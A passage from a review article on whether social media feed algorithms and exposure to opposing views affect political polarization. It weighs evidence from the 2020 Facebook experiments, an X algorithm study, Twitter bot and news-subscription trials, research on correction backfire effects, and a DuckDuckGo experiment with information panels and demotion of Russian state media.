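| All attitudes to policy and current news | +0.12 SD | +0.02 SD |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 SD | +0.04 SD |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 SD | 0.00 SD |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 SD | +0.01 SD |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 SD | 0.00 SD |

Higher numbers on the attitude measures mean more conservative or more pro-Kremlin answers. Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except the last, while switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. For the combined index of attitudes, the 95% interval for switching on runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. 25.2% of those who switched to the algorithm considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.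 The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, though the sample was too small to test this properly.

The null result for switching the algorithm off is precise enough to distinguish it from the significant result for switching it on, which an imprecise null would not be. The group that switched off was three times as large as the group that switched on, and the reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.06 SD for the combined index. If switching off had undone the effect of switching on, the estimate would have been around −0.12 SD, far outside that range.

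Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. They used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. Posts from news organisations made up 26.7% of the chronological feed but 11.3% of the algorithmic one. The algorithmic feed had more posts from political activists (27.3% versus 21.5%) and more conservative posts (17.1% versus 14.6%). People who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, which contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched. People who switched the algorithm off kept following the same accounts.

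This could explain why chronological feeds had no detectable effect on Facebook users' attitudes. An algorithm that has already influenced which Pages and groups someone follows still affects what they see after it stops ordering the posts. This may also explain why quitting Facebook for six weeks appeared to reduce support for Trump, though not significantly after adjustment, since people who quit stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow there.

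The explanation is open to doubt because participants had chosen their original feeds, although a computer decided who switched. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more often had a college education (63% against 56%) and used X more for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after reweighting each group to resemble the other. But they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, which might affect both which feed people prefer and how they respond to a new one.

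A result from X in 2023 also may not apply to Facebook in 2020. X's algorithm favoured conservative posts for users of both parties, and an algorithm with different priorities could move opinion in another direction or not at all. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) quotes Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, who considers the findings complementary to the Meta experiments rather than contradictory. Nobody has published the equivalent experiment on Facebook, which would randomly give the algorithm to people who have never had it. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Nyhan and colleagues, who found no sign that the effect of reducing like-minded content depended on how long people had been on Facebook, although newer users might be less set in their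 ways.

The X experiment shows that switching an algorithm on can change users' opinions on policy and current events even when switching it off does not. Neither switch had an effect on affective polarization, the outcome at the centre of the argument about Facebook.

### Effects too small or too slow to detect

Nyhan and colleagues ruled out effects of 0.12 SD or more for Facebook users in general, but not effects as small as 0.03 SD. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports an effect of about that size. In its 2024–25 experiment, redesigned feeds lowered an index of affective polarization by 0.027 SD.

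By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, a simple comparison that could reliably detect 0.03 SD would need

2 × (2.8 ÷ 0.03)² ≈ 17,400 people

in each group, or about 35,000 altogether. The experiment on like-minded sources had 23,377, but with its adjustments for earlier survey answers it could detect 0.019 SD among the participants themselves. If the intervention had lowered their polarization by 0.027 SD, the researchers would very probably have noticed. The objection about small effects is therefore strong against claims about all Facebook users and fairly weak against claims about the volunteers.

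Nyhan and colleagues' study could have missed an effect on voting large enough to decide a close election. When they planned it, they calculated that about 24,500 people would let them detect a change of 1.6 percentage points in vote choice among likely voters, and many elections are decided by less than that.

Time presents a harder problem. Suppose, implausibly, that Facebook's algorithm were now responsible for all of the long-term growth in affective polarization, 0.021 SD a year, and that switching it off stopped the growth without reversing it. After three months, the treatment group would be less polarized than the control group by

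0.021 × ¼ ≈ 0.005 SD

This is about a quarter of the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. Even if Facebook were entirely to blame, a three-month experiment would probably have produced a null result. *The Politics of Social Media Research* (Hendrix and Barrett, 2024) reports that Matthew Gentzkow, a Stanford economist who worked on the deactivation experiment, likewise said the study could not establish "in a decade-long sense" whether social media causes polarization.

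Short experiments can also get the direction of an effect wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, so a two-week trial would make smoking look good for them. Nyhan and colleagues note, however, that the effects of political information on opinion are often temporary. If each month's effect wears off, years of exposure may have little more effect than three months. The 2020 data cannot show which pattern applies to feeds.

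The experiments' timing may have mattered as much as their length. Wagner told Hendrix that researchers are probably least likely to find a reduction in polarization during an election campaign. Ideally, he said, the experiments would have started nearly two years before the vote, with some people's feeds changing early and others' late. But the opportunity only arose in the spring of 2020, so the team had to design the studies quickly. The objection to the timing is reasonable, but the X experiment took place in the summer of 2023, more than a year before the next presidential election, and affective polarization did not change then either.

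### Effects that pass from one user to another

Interference occurs when one person's treatment affects another person's outcome. Eckles, Karrer and Ugander (2014), in *Design and analysis of experiments in networks*, observe that on a social network this happens by design, because users supply each other's content. In a simplified form,

effect of changing everyone's feed = effect of your own feed + effect of other people's feeds

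An experiment that changes scattered individuals' feeds measures only the direct effect on those individuals. In the like-minded experiment, about 11,700 of Facebook's 231 million monthly American users, or one in 20,000, had the altered feed. If they were scattered at random, a participant with 300 friends had about a 1.5% chance of being friends with anyone else in the treatment group. Everyone else kept reading, sharing and arguing as before. Someone with a chronological feed still saw posts that friends had found through the algorithm and shared, and publishers still wrote headlines to suit the algorithm that nearly all their readers had.

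The indirect effect can be larger than the direct one. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite a nationwide Facebook experiment in which users could announce that they had voted and see how many others had. The feature led to about 60,000 extra votes among the people who saw it and an estimated 280,000 more among their friends. Comparing individuals alone would have captured less than a fifth of the total effect.

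Companies encounter the same problem when they test products. *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes a test of a change for viewers of "stories" (short temporary posts) that was expected to affect creators too. When the researchers assigned users individually, each creator's audience included both treated and untreated viewers, and the estimated effects on creators were small and not significant. When they assigned clusters of connected users, the estimated effects were larger. *Towards Reliable Social A/B Testing* (2026) reports that assignment by cluster also reduced this kind of spillover on Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform.

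Cluster assignment has a price, which helps explain why academics seldom use it. People in the same cluster resemble each other, so each additional person adds less information. The required sample grows by a factor of

1 + (people per cluster − 1) × correlation within clusters

With clusters of 100 people and a correlation of 0.05 between their attitudes, a study needs 5.95 times as many people, so one that needed 23,000 separate individuals would need about 137,000 in clusters. Without a platform's help, researchers who rely on volunteers' browser extensions also cannot change the feeds of entire groups of friends, as *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains.

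Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that interference and hysteresis generally push estimates toward zero, and that this bias may explain many of the field's null results. Their warning is persuasive, but they do not show that the true effects are large. Interactions between users can also dampen or reverse an effect. If every feed demoted insults, for example, some publishers might switch to provocations that the software did not recognise. Stray and colleagues expect their redesigned feeds to reduce polarization more if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because people who create posts would adapt, but they have not tested this. No published experiment has measured how changing an entire network's feeds affects its members' polarization.

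Interference also matters less for some questions than for others. The 2020 experiment closely matches the situation of someone who switches their own feed to chronological order while their friends keep the algorithm. It is much less informative about the effects of a law that would make every feed chronological.

### Volunteers and unusual users

Few of the people Meta invited agreed to take part, so the null results might reflect an unusual sample. But after weighting, Nyhan and colleagues' sample had similar demographics to Facebook users in a separate survey that recruited people at random. Participants who dropped out did not differ significantly from those who stayed. Both findings make it less likely that an unusual mix of ages or education levels produced the null results.

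The remaining worry concerns people whose experience is far from average. Suppose that a feed strongly radicalises 2% of its users, moving them by half a standard deviation, and does nothing to the rest. The average effect would be

0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD

and none of the 2020 experiments could have detected it. On Facebook, 2% of monthly American users is more than 4 million people. Nyhan and colleagues found no significant effects in particular groups, but their tests could only detect an effect in a group that the researchers had thought to define and whose members were willing to join a study run with Meta. Someone deep in a conspiracy movement may have been unlikely to click on the invitation.

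### Meta's influence on what the researchers studied

Wagner was in the best position to judge whether Meta influenced the results, because he observed more than 500 hours of meetings and conducted 41 interviews with Meta's researchers and the academic team. He concluded that the studies were rigorous, carefully checked and trustworthy. His complaint about "independence by permission" was mainly about Meta's power over which questions the academics could ask.

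Some of the academics wanted to invent interventions that Facebook might later adopt. Meta refused, so the academics tested changes such as a chronological feed or a period away from the platform. The null results therefore show only that a short list of fairly simple changes did not reduce polarization. They provide no evidence about ranking systems designed to reduce it.

The academics also never held the raw data. They could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it, but they had to know what to ask for. One team requested data on who follows whom and was refused. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team was using a different kind of network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding. Columbia Journalism Review reported a more favourable account from several of the academics and Wagner himself. They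 said Meta had provided virtually all the data requested and had not tried to influence the research.

Meta also helped decide the order of publication. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the experiments on the platforms to be the least likely to show large effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. The academics agreed. The order had an innocent justification, because the experiments were quicker to analyse and easier to place in leading journals. Still, the first headlines about a project with 17 planned papers came from those Meta expected to contain the least bad news.

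The project has also been accused of giving Meta control over the coding of variables. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), both members of the project, reject this accusation in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*. Their critics respond that academics who rely on a platform's own classifiers make their findings hard for others to replicate. The project did rely on Meta's software, for instance to classify participants and sources as liberal or conservative. If the software often made mistakes, the experiment would have demoted the wrong posts and its estimates would have shrunk toward zero. Nyhan and colleagues partly checked for this by leaving out participants whom the software had placed near the political centre, where mistakes are most likely, and the results were consistent with the originals.

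None of this gives much reason to doubt the estimates. The best-supported complaint is that Meta limited which remedies could be tested, then publicly treated the results as a judgment on its platforms as a whole.

### What the 2020 results rule out

The experiments rule out the possibility that showing fewer like-minded posts to one person at a time would quickly and greatly reduce polarization among adults who already used Facebook in the United States in late 2020. They also make it unlikely that a chronological feed or the removal of reshares would do so. This matters because many critics had proposed these changes as remedies. Anyone who still recommends them to reduce polarization has to argue that the benefits appear only over years, only for new users or only when everybody switches.

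The experiments do not rule out any of those possibilities. They also could not test whether Facebook's ranking has altered politics by changing how politicians and news organisations behave, because such changes would have affected the treatment and control groups alike. Hendrix and Barrett consider leaked company documents more informative on this point. In one, Facebook's researchers recorded complaints from European politicians that the platform rewarded attacks on opponents. Such documents are evidence of an incentive, but they contain no comparison showing how much it changed politicians' conduct or voters' opinions.

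To estimate effects of that kind, researchers would need to compare whole communities rather than individuals. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite studies that have done this in other settings, including a field experiment on Reddit that used the site's separate forums and studies that compared entire municipalities. Some researchers have also used Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges to estimate its effect on students' mental health. That approach captures the effect of a whole campus joining at once, but it works only if the colleges Facebook reached first were not already changing differently from the rest.

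## Does showing people opposing views push them further apart?

The 2020 Facebook experiment on like-minded sources was a weak test of opposing views, because most of the posts that replaced like-minded ones came from politically neutral accounts. Other researchers have tested opposing views directly, by paying or encouraging people to follow, read or watch the other side. In the best-known of these experiments, Republicans who were offered money to follow a liberal Twitter account became more conservative. Later experiments have mostly found no change or a slight softening.

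### Two rival predictions

Research on contact between hostile groups suggests that showing people opposing views could bring them closer together. People form stereotypes of a group they never deal with, and many studies find that contact with its members can weaken those stereotypes and make compromise easier. Bail and colleagues point out that this research concerns people who deal with each other in person. A politician's post in a feed may not have the same effect.

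Research on motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence by whether it supports what one already believes, predicts the opposite. Someone who reads an unwelcome argument may search for reasons to reject it and end up with more arguments for their own side than they had before. This should happen mainly to people with firm views, since someone with no position on a policy has nothing to defend.

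*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (2026) describes a mathematical model in which people can move toward the opinions they encounter or away from them, and both processes could operate at once. In this model, more exposure to the other side increases polarization if repulsion dominates. A platform that doesn't know which process is stronger among its users could therefore increase polarization by either adding or removing opposing views. Finding out which is stronger requires experiments on real people.

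### Following the other side on Twitter

In October 2017, Bail and colleagues surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later they offered a random subset of each group $11 to follow an automated account, or bot, for a month. They told participants that the bot would retweet 24 messages a day, but not what the messages would be about. Democrats got a conservative bot and Republicans a liberal one. The bots retweeted random messages from a list of 4,176 political accounts belonging to politicians, commentators, media organisations and nonprofit groups.

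About 57% of the Republicans and 65% of the Democrats accepted the offer to follow a bot. The researchers paid up to $18 more for weekly surveys that asked what the bot had posted. Twice a day, the bot posted a picture of an animal, which it deleted just before each survey so participants could not look up the answer.

Before and after the month, participants answered ten questions about policy on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans assigned to the liberal bot ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those in the control group (p = 0.008, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments). That is about the same as each person moving one of ten answers by a little over one step. The Democrats' shift of 0.02 points to the left was not significant (p = 0.45).

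Bail and colleagues had predicted beforehand that conservatives would be more likely to harden, and many readers took the result as confirmation. The evidence for a difference between the parties is weaker than it looks. The published test statistics imply standard errors of about 0.045 points for Republicans and 0.026 for Democrats. Republicans moved away from the other side by 0.10 points more than Democrats did, and the standard error of that difference is

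√(0.045² + 0.026²) = 0.052 points

The difference is about 1.9 standard errors, which is borderline statistically significant. The experiment gives good evidence that Republicans' views hardened but leaves open whether Democrats would react differently.

The larger figures that people often quote from the study are complier effects:

| Republicans the estimate applies to | Number | Shift to the right |
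|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the liberal bot | 316 | 0.12 points |
| Those who followed it for the whole month | 181 | 0.19 points |
| Those who answered some of the questions about its posts | 121 | 0.31 points |
| Those who answered all of them | 53 | 0.60 points |

The complier effects in this table would grow with stricter definitions of compliance even if attention made no difference, because a stricter definition gives a smaller divisor. Only 17% of the assigned Republicans answered every question, and 0.12 ÷ 0.17 is about 0.7, not far from the reported 0.60. The table alone therefore can't show that people hardened more when they read the bot more closely.

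The last row is valid only if the bot also had no effect on people who followed it for a month but got one question wrong. Each row is calculated as if the bot affected only that row's group, so the rows cannot all be right. The 0.60 estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.14 to 1.06 points. The average of 0.12 points, or 0.11 SD, is the safest number to use.

It is also unclear what about the bot caused the shift. Bail and colleagues carried out checks that made them confident it did not come from participants' awareness of being studied, or from one bot's messages being more extreme than the other's. They could not exclude three other explanations:

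- Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, rather than to opposing views.
- They may have reacted to the women and members of racial and ethnic minorities whose messages the liberal bot retweeted.
- They may have resented hearing from prominent political figures, who are more polarized than ordinary voters.

If the third explanation is correct, posts from ordinary people on the other side might not have the same effect. The experiment also paid people to read messages that many Twitter users would otherwise scroll past.

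### Subscribing to opposing news outlets on Facebook

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, tested a gentler intervention on a much larger sample. He recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements in February and March 2018 and randomly assigned them to a liberal, conservative or control group. At the end of a survey, the liberal group saw buttons inviting them to subscribe to four liberal news outlets, usually HuffPost, MSNBC, The New York Times and Slate. The conservative group saw buttons for four conservative outlets, usually Fox News, National Review, The Wall Street Journal and The Washington Times. Levy told people that the outlets could offer them new perspectives, but he did not pay them to subscribe. Once people subscribed, Facebook's algorithm determined which of the outlets' posts they saw.

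Of the people offered outlets from the other side, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets from their own side. Subscribers also read some of the outlets' news. Among 1,835 participants who installed a browser extension, those offered liberal outlets and those offered conservative outlets began to visit different news sites. The gap in political slant between the sites the two groups visited was 14% as large as the ordinary gap between liberals and conservatives.

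About two months later, 17,635 people answered a final survey. Participants offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 SD lower on an index of affective polarization than those offered like-minded ones, and the complier effect was 0.06 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the parties was 0.58 degrees smaller. Levy notes that the same gap grew by 3.8 to 10.5 degrees between 1996 and 2016, depending on the survey sample. The offer therefore offset between one and three years of growth. He found no detectable change in political opinions, which he measured with twenty questions about issues and politicians in the news.

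The main estimate compares opposing news with like-minded news, so either could have caused the difference. Comparisons with the control group suggest that opposing news reduced hostility, rather than like-minded news raising it. Levy is cautious about these comparisons because 49% of the control group finished the final survey, compared with 46% of the two treatment groups. The two treatment groups dropped out at the same rate, so the main estimate does not have this problem.

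Levy also found that when people subscribed to an outlet from the other side, Facebook's algorithm showed them substantially fewer of that outlet's posts than when they subscribed to one from their own side. He concludes that the algorithm may be increasing polarization by filtering out news that would reduce it. This is plausible, but the experiment did not vary the algorithm, and participants may have ignored the missing posts even if they had seen them.

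### Reading extreme outlets and watching CNN

The outlets in Levy's experiment were mostly mainstream, so they may have been too mild to provoke anyone. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) designed an experiment in which opposing views ought to push people further apart. They gave liberals an incentive to read political articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives one to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. Participants had to read one article every other day for twelve days, paste in its address and write a short reaction.

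About two thirds of the group complied with each task. Browsing records showed that they spent 2 minutes 40 seconds on average on each assigned article, compared with 40 seconds on a typical news page. In the final survey, the 505 people in the treatment group were no more extreme than the 279 in the control group on the economy, climate change, immigration, guns or Donald Trump, and no more hostile to the other party. The same was true of strong partisans, whom motivated reasoning should affect most.

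A few results suggested that seeing opposing views pushed people apart. For example, participants felt colder toward people who disagreed with them about immigration, and had a poorer understanding of people who disagreed with them about the economy. These effects were between 0.1 and 0.3 SD, and none remained significant after Casas and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. A small shift toward more moderate views on guns also lost significance after the correction.

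The study was too small to contradict Bail and colleagues. By the rule of 2.8 standard errors, it could reliably detect an effect of

2.8 × √(1/505 + 1/279) = 0.21 SD

before any adjustment for earlier answers. Even with that adjustment, it could have missed an effect of 0.11 SD, the size of the Republicans' shift on Twitter. The participants also did not find the outlets especially extreme. They rated the outlets' views between 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale of extremity.

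Broockman and Kalla (2025), in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, tested far more exposure by paying regular Fox News viewers to watch CNN for 30 days in 2020. The roughly 800 people in the study reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022). Any tendency of opposing views to harden committed partisans should have shown up in this group.

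Fox viewers who switched to CNN became more negative about Trump and other Republican politicians and more supportive of voting by mail, Columbia Journalism Review reports. They did not change their party or their views on race, climate change and policing. In an interview with Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla emphasized that networks report information that helps their own side and leave out what hurts it, so a Fox viewer who turns to CNN encounters news they would not otherwise have heard. This may be why the viewers moderated, since it is easier to prepare a counterargument to a familiar opinion than to an event one knew nothing about.

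An experiment in Türkiye suggests that the softening also happens outside the United States. According to DRG Links' summary, *Media and Polarization*, encouraging people there to visit news sites with different political standpoints reduced polarization, but pro-government media may also make people more satisfied with a low level of democracy.

### Changing the browser home page

*The consequences of online partisan media* reports another experiment, which changed a default setting. During the 2018 US midterm campaign, Andrew Guess of Princeton and three colleagues asked a random third of their 1,037 participants to make Fox News their browser's home page for a month, and another third to use HuffPost. The rest changed nothing. All the participants had already agreed to let software record the websites they visited. The researchers assigned the sites without regard to participants' politics,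 so each site matched some people's views and opposed others'.

The nudge changed people's reading habits. According to Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), people in the Fox group visited nearly four more pages a day on its site and spent about two minutes on them, while the HuffPost group visited one more page and spent about 50 seconds on it. Participants had previously spent about 34 minutes a week on all news sites, so the Fox group's news reading rose by roughly 40%. In the eighth week, after the month had ended, that group was still making 3.7 extra visits a day, according to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions* (2021).

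Neither feelings toward the parties nor voting detectably changed, though the HuffPost group's views on immigration became more liberal over time. With about 350 people in each group, the researchers could have missed effects of up to 0.2 standard deviations. Both groups also got better at telling real recent events from invented ones.

Both groups lost trust in the mainstream press, however, and the researchers could still detect the drop almost a year later. This was a side effect rather than a reversal of the intended effect, and it lasted far longer than most effects in this field. JungHwan Yang, one of the researchers, worries that people who distrust the press will become harder to reach with information that challenges their beliefs. The experiment did not show this, but it does show that a study that measures only political attitudes can miss the main thing an intervention changed.

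### Do factual corrections strengthen false beliefs?

The word "backfire" became popular through a separate claim, that telling people a belief is false makes them hold it more strongly. That claim is about a single message correcting a fact, whereas Bail and colleagues studied weeks of exposure to opposing opinions. They say their experiment did not test it.

The claim comes from experiments published in 2010 by Jason Reifler and Brendan Nyhan, who later led the Facebook study of like-minded sources. In 2005 they asked 130 students to read a mock news story in which President George W. Bush defended the Iraq war. Some students, chosen at random, read a version with a correction, which cited an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among conservatives, 64% of those who read the correction believed that Iraq had possessed such weapons, compared with 32%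 of those who did not.

Only 33 of the students were conservatives. If about half of them read the correction, five or six people account for the difference. When Nyhan and Reifler repeated the test in 2006 with a simpler story and question, the correction worked on conservatives. A correction about tax cuts did backfire among conservatives that year. Another, about stem-cell research, failed to persuade liberals but did not strengthen their belief. So corrections backfired in two of the original work's four tests, all with students at one university.

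The finding spread much further than that evidence justified. The Washington Post featured the Iraq result, as Nyhan noted in *Corrections research in Washington Post*. *Nudges in a post-truth world*, a paper on the ethics of nudging, said researchers had documented the effect many times and used it to argue for nudging people instead of reasoning with them.

In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2016) looked for a backfire effect in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They corrected claims on 52 issues, choosing polarized subjects on which the effect seemed most likely, and did not find it on any of them. Most people moved at least part of the way toward the facts, even when those facts embarrassed their own side. The researchers told Poynter (2016) that people were especially glad to accept a correction that contradicted the other party. Motivated reasoning therefore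 affected how far people moved toward the facts, but did not make them move away.

Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) points out that such a study cannot prove that corrections never backfire, especially in other countries or on other kinds of belief. But other teams have reached similar results. *Processing political misinformation*, which tested corrections of Trump's statements, found no backfire effect in either of its two experiments.

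A second version of the claim concerns memory rather than politics. Denying a myth usually requires repeating it, and people may later remember the myth but forget the denial. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* repeated an earlier experiment that had found this effect. The effect did not appear, even in an added condition that should have made it more likely, in which people saw a list of myths marked as false with no facts to replace them. *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, a review, concludes that the effect is uncommon but remains a risk when someone repeats a falsehood without clearly saying it is false.

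Poor measurement may explain some of the early findings. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2021) found that apparent backfire effects were closely linked to unreliable survey questions, meaning ones that the same person tends to answer differently when asked twice.

Random variation in people's answers can make a correction seem to backfire. Suppose a correction lowers everyone's belief in a myth by 1 point on a ten-point scale, but each answer also varies at random with an SD of 1.5 points. The change between two answers then has a random SD of 1.5 × √2 = 2.1 points, and about 32% of people will appear to believe the myth more strongly after the correction, even though everyone believes it less. With a better question, whose answers vary with an SD of only 0.5 points, the figure falls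 to 8%. A control group prevents this error in the average, but small groups and single questions still make chance reversals more likely.

Nyhan has since revised his view, arguing in *Why "backfire effects" do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that researchers and journalists exaggerated his finding and that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. He suggests that false beliefs last partly because politicians and media outlets keep repeating them and tie them to group identity. If new falsehoods outweigh the benefit of corrections, fact-checkers need to reach the people who spread them rather than stop issuing corrections.

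These findings come mainly from surveys that showed participants corrections in private, and people may react differently to a public correction under their own post. *From emergence to amplification*, a review of work on health misinformation, cites two earlier reviews that found no risk of a reverse effect. It also cites research in which fact-checks and media-literacy tips made people more suspicious of both true and false information.

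### Why Republicans on Twitter hardened when others did not

The table compares the main experiments that exposed people to partisan sources for days or weeks.

| Experiment | Participants | Source | Dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots, 2017 | Partisans who often used Twitter | Politicians, commentators, media and nonprofits from the other side | 24 posts a day for a month, with paid quizzes | Republicans' policy views 0.11 SD more conservative; no detected change for Democrats |
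| Facebook subscriptions, 2018 | Facebook users | Mostly mainstream outlets from either side | Whatever the feed showed over two months | Hostility 0.03 SD lower with opposing outlets; no detected change in opinions |
| Browser home pages, 2018 | Web users who shared their browsing records | Fox News or HuffPost, regardless of the person's politics | One month as the home page | Little change in attitudes; lower trust in the press |
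| Extreme news sites | Members of an online survey panel | Outlets at the far end of the other side | Six articles in twelve days | No robust change |
| CNN for Fox viewers, 2020 | Mostly Republicans | CNN | 30 days of paid viewing | More negative views of Trump; no change of party |

Party alone cannot explain the Twitter result, because the CNN experiment also recruited Republicans and moved their views in the opposite direction. Heavy exposure cannot explain it either. The source is a more plausible explanation, since Twitter participants read short messages from partisan figures, while CNN viewers watched hours of news. Platforms can also choose posts more carefully than a bot that retweets at random. Stray and colleagues, for instance, inserted posts that challenge political stereotypes.

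Whether people choose to see opposing views may also affect how they respond. In Levy's experiment, people knew which outlets they were subscribing to and could refuse, and those who accepted opposing outlets were slightly more open to new ideas than those who declined. Bail and colleagues' participants did not know what they had signed up for. But the readers of extreme sites also had little choice of outlet, and their views did not detectably harden.

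The experiments also measured different things. Bail and colleagues asked about policy, whereas Levy found that feelings toward the parties softened. Someone can become more conservative and less hostile to Democrats at the same time, so the two results do not strictly conflict. The Republicans' shift may also have been a fluke. If neither bot had any effect, there would be only about a 1.6% chance of a result as strong as p = 0.008 in at least one of the two party groups. But researchers have run many experiments on this subject, and surprising results attract the most attention.

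### How common are reverse effects?

Of the five experiments in the table, only the Twitter study found a reverse effect that held up under statistical testing, and only in one of the two parties. Broader reviews also suggest that reverse effects are the exception. Conference notes on snurb.info describe an in-progress review of research since 2010 on exposure to opposing views. About 31% of the studies found that exposure directly reduced polarization and 42% found no direct effect, so at most 27% could have found an increase. The studies that found a reduction were mostly one-off surveys without random assignment. Experiments and surveys that followed people over time mostly found no effect.

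*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pooled results from 25 published studies, which tested 77 treatments of various kinds for reducing hostility between the parties. On average, the treatments reduced hostility by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, but the benefit faded within two weeks. We can learn little from this average about how often individual treatments backfired. Still, the results suggest that researchers who want to reduce hostility have more reason to worry that a treatment's benefit will fade than that it will backfire.

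Some people can still react badly even when the average person doesn't. *Political overconfidence worsens polarization in online debates* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which people who overestimated their political knowledge tended to become more hostile after talking online with opponents. These people were already overconfident, so something else about them may explain the hostility. Reactions also differ between places. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026) reports a Facebook field experiment that randomly showed people supportive comments, opposing comments, both or none beneath posts. The comments had the largest effect in conservative areas. In a companion survey, supportive and opposing comments alike increased the time people spent looking at a post by up to 43%, which engagement-based ranking would reward.

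## Do labels, warnings and corrections change what people do?

Corrections seldom make people believe a falsehood more strongly, but platforms want labels and corrections to change behaviour as well as belief, so that people click on, share and post fewer false stories. Labels usually improve judgements of accuracy in survey experiments, though results in live products are more mixed. Notes attached to individual posts on X reduce reposts of them, while information panels on a search engine and ratings of news sites had no detectable effect on how much people read from unreliable sources. Users who receive a public correction don't detectably post more accurately afterwards, and some may post less accurately.

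### Judgements of accuracy in surveys

In a pooled analysis of 30 studies, fact-checks reduced belief in misinformation by 0.29 standard deviations on average, which is large compared with most effects in this field. In an experiment with simulated Facebook posts, fact-check labels cut participants' stated intention to share false posts by nearly half.

However, labels and warnings can change what people believe without changing what they share. Sharevski, Distler and Alt (2025), in *Helps me Take the Post With a Grain of Salt*, showed manipulated political content to 925 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign and to another 649 after it. People rated the content as less accurate when a warning covered it, or when it carried both a label and a note written by other users. Neither treatment changed their willingness to share it. Many participants said that sharing inauthentic material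 would make them look bad, and a label cannot deter people who would not have shared the content anyway.

Survey participants also have to look at each post to answer questions about it, whereas someone scrolling through a feed may never notice the label. Only a test in a live product can show how much of the effect remains.

### Information panels and demotion on DuckDuckGo

A field experiment on the search engine DuckDuckGo compared informing people about misinformation with moving it down the page. Between January and April 2023, researchers working with the company randomly assigned 463,024 pages of search results to a control version or one of nine altered versions. All the searches concerned Russia or Ukraine, and every page linked to at least one of eleven Russian state-affiliated sites, such as RT and Sputnik, with a record of publishing falsehoods.

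Six of the altered versions had an information panel, either above or beside the results, with a Wikipedia passage and a link to the full article. The passage described the refugee crisis after Russia invaded Ukraine, the international condemnation of the invasion, or censorship in Russia. Another version had a row of related news stories at the top of the page. The last two lowered the rank of the Russian sites by a random factor, centred on 8 in the strong version and 6 in the weak one.

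| Change to the page | Clicks on the Russian sites | Clicks on news |
|---|---|---|
| Strong demotion | Down from 5.84% of pages to 2.90% | Small change |
| Weak demotion | Down 29%, to about 4.2% of pages | Small change |
| Information panels | No significant change | Up by less than 0.5% with the censorship panels; no significant change with the others |
| Related news stories | No significant change after correction for multiple tests | Up 40% |

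Demotion worked because people mostly click on what is near the top. Users chose one of the first three results 62% of the time, and each step down the page was associated with 26% lower odds of a click on a Russian state site. Demotion did not make people significantly more likely to leave without clicking anything. The related news stories attracted plenty of clicks but did not detectably reduce clicks on the Russian sites. A software error lost about a month of data on clicks within the news module, so the 40% figure relies partly on estimates.

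The null result for the panels is informative because the experiment was so large. If the ten versions appeared equally often, each had about 46,000 pages, and by the rule of 2.8 standard errors the researchers could reliably detect a change of

2.8 × √(2 × 0.0584 × 0.9416 ÷ 46,000) = 0.0043

or 0.43 percentage points. A panel that cut clicks on the Russian sites by more than about 7% would probably have produced a significant result. The true margin is somewhat wider, because DuckDuckGo does not track its users and the researchers could not tell when several pages came from the same person.

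But the panels were weak warnings. They did not identify which results came from Russian state media, and two of the three passages said that Russia had invaded Ukraine, which most people searching for news of the war in 2023 presumably knew. Users clicked the panels' own links on fewer than 3 pages in 1,000. The experiment therefore gives little reason to expect much from a general notice at the top of a page, but it did not test a label on the link itself.

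It also measured only clicks. A panel could have made readers more sceptical of an article they then opened, and the click data would not show it. The same limit applies to demotion, because halving the clicks on a site does not show that anyone's beliefs changed. When Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues removed posts by untrustworthy sources from people's Facebook and Instagram feeds in 2020, exposure to those sources in the feed fell by about 70%, but belief in false claims did not measurably change.

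### Ratings of news sources

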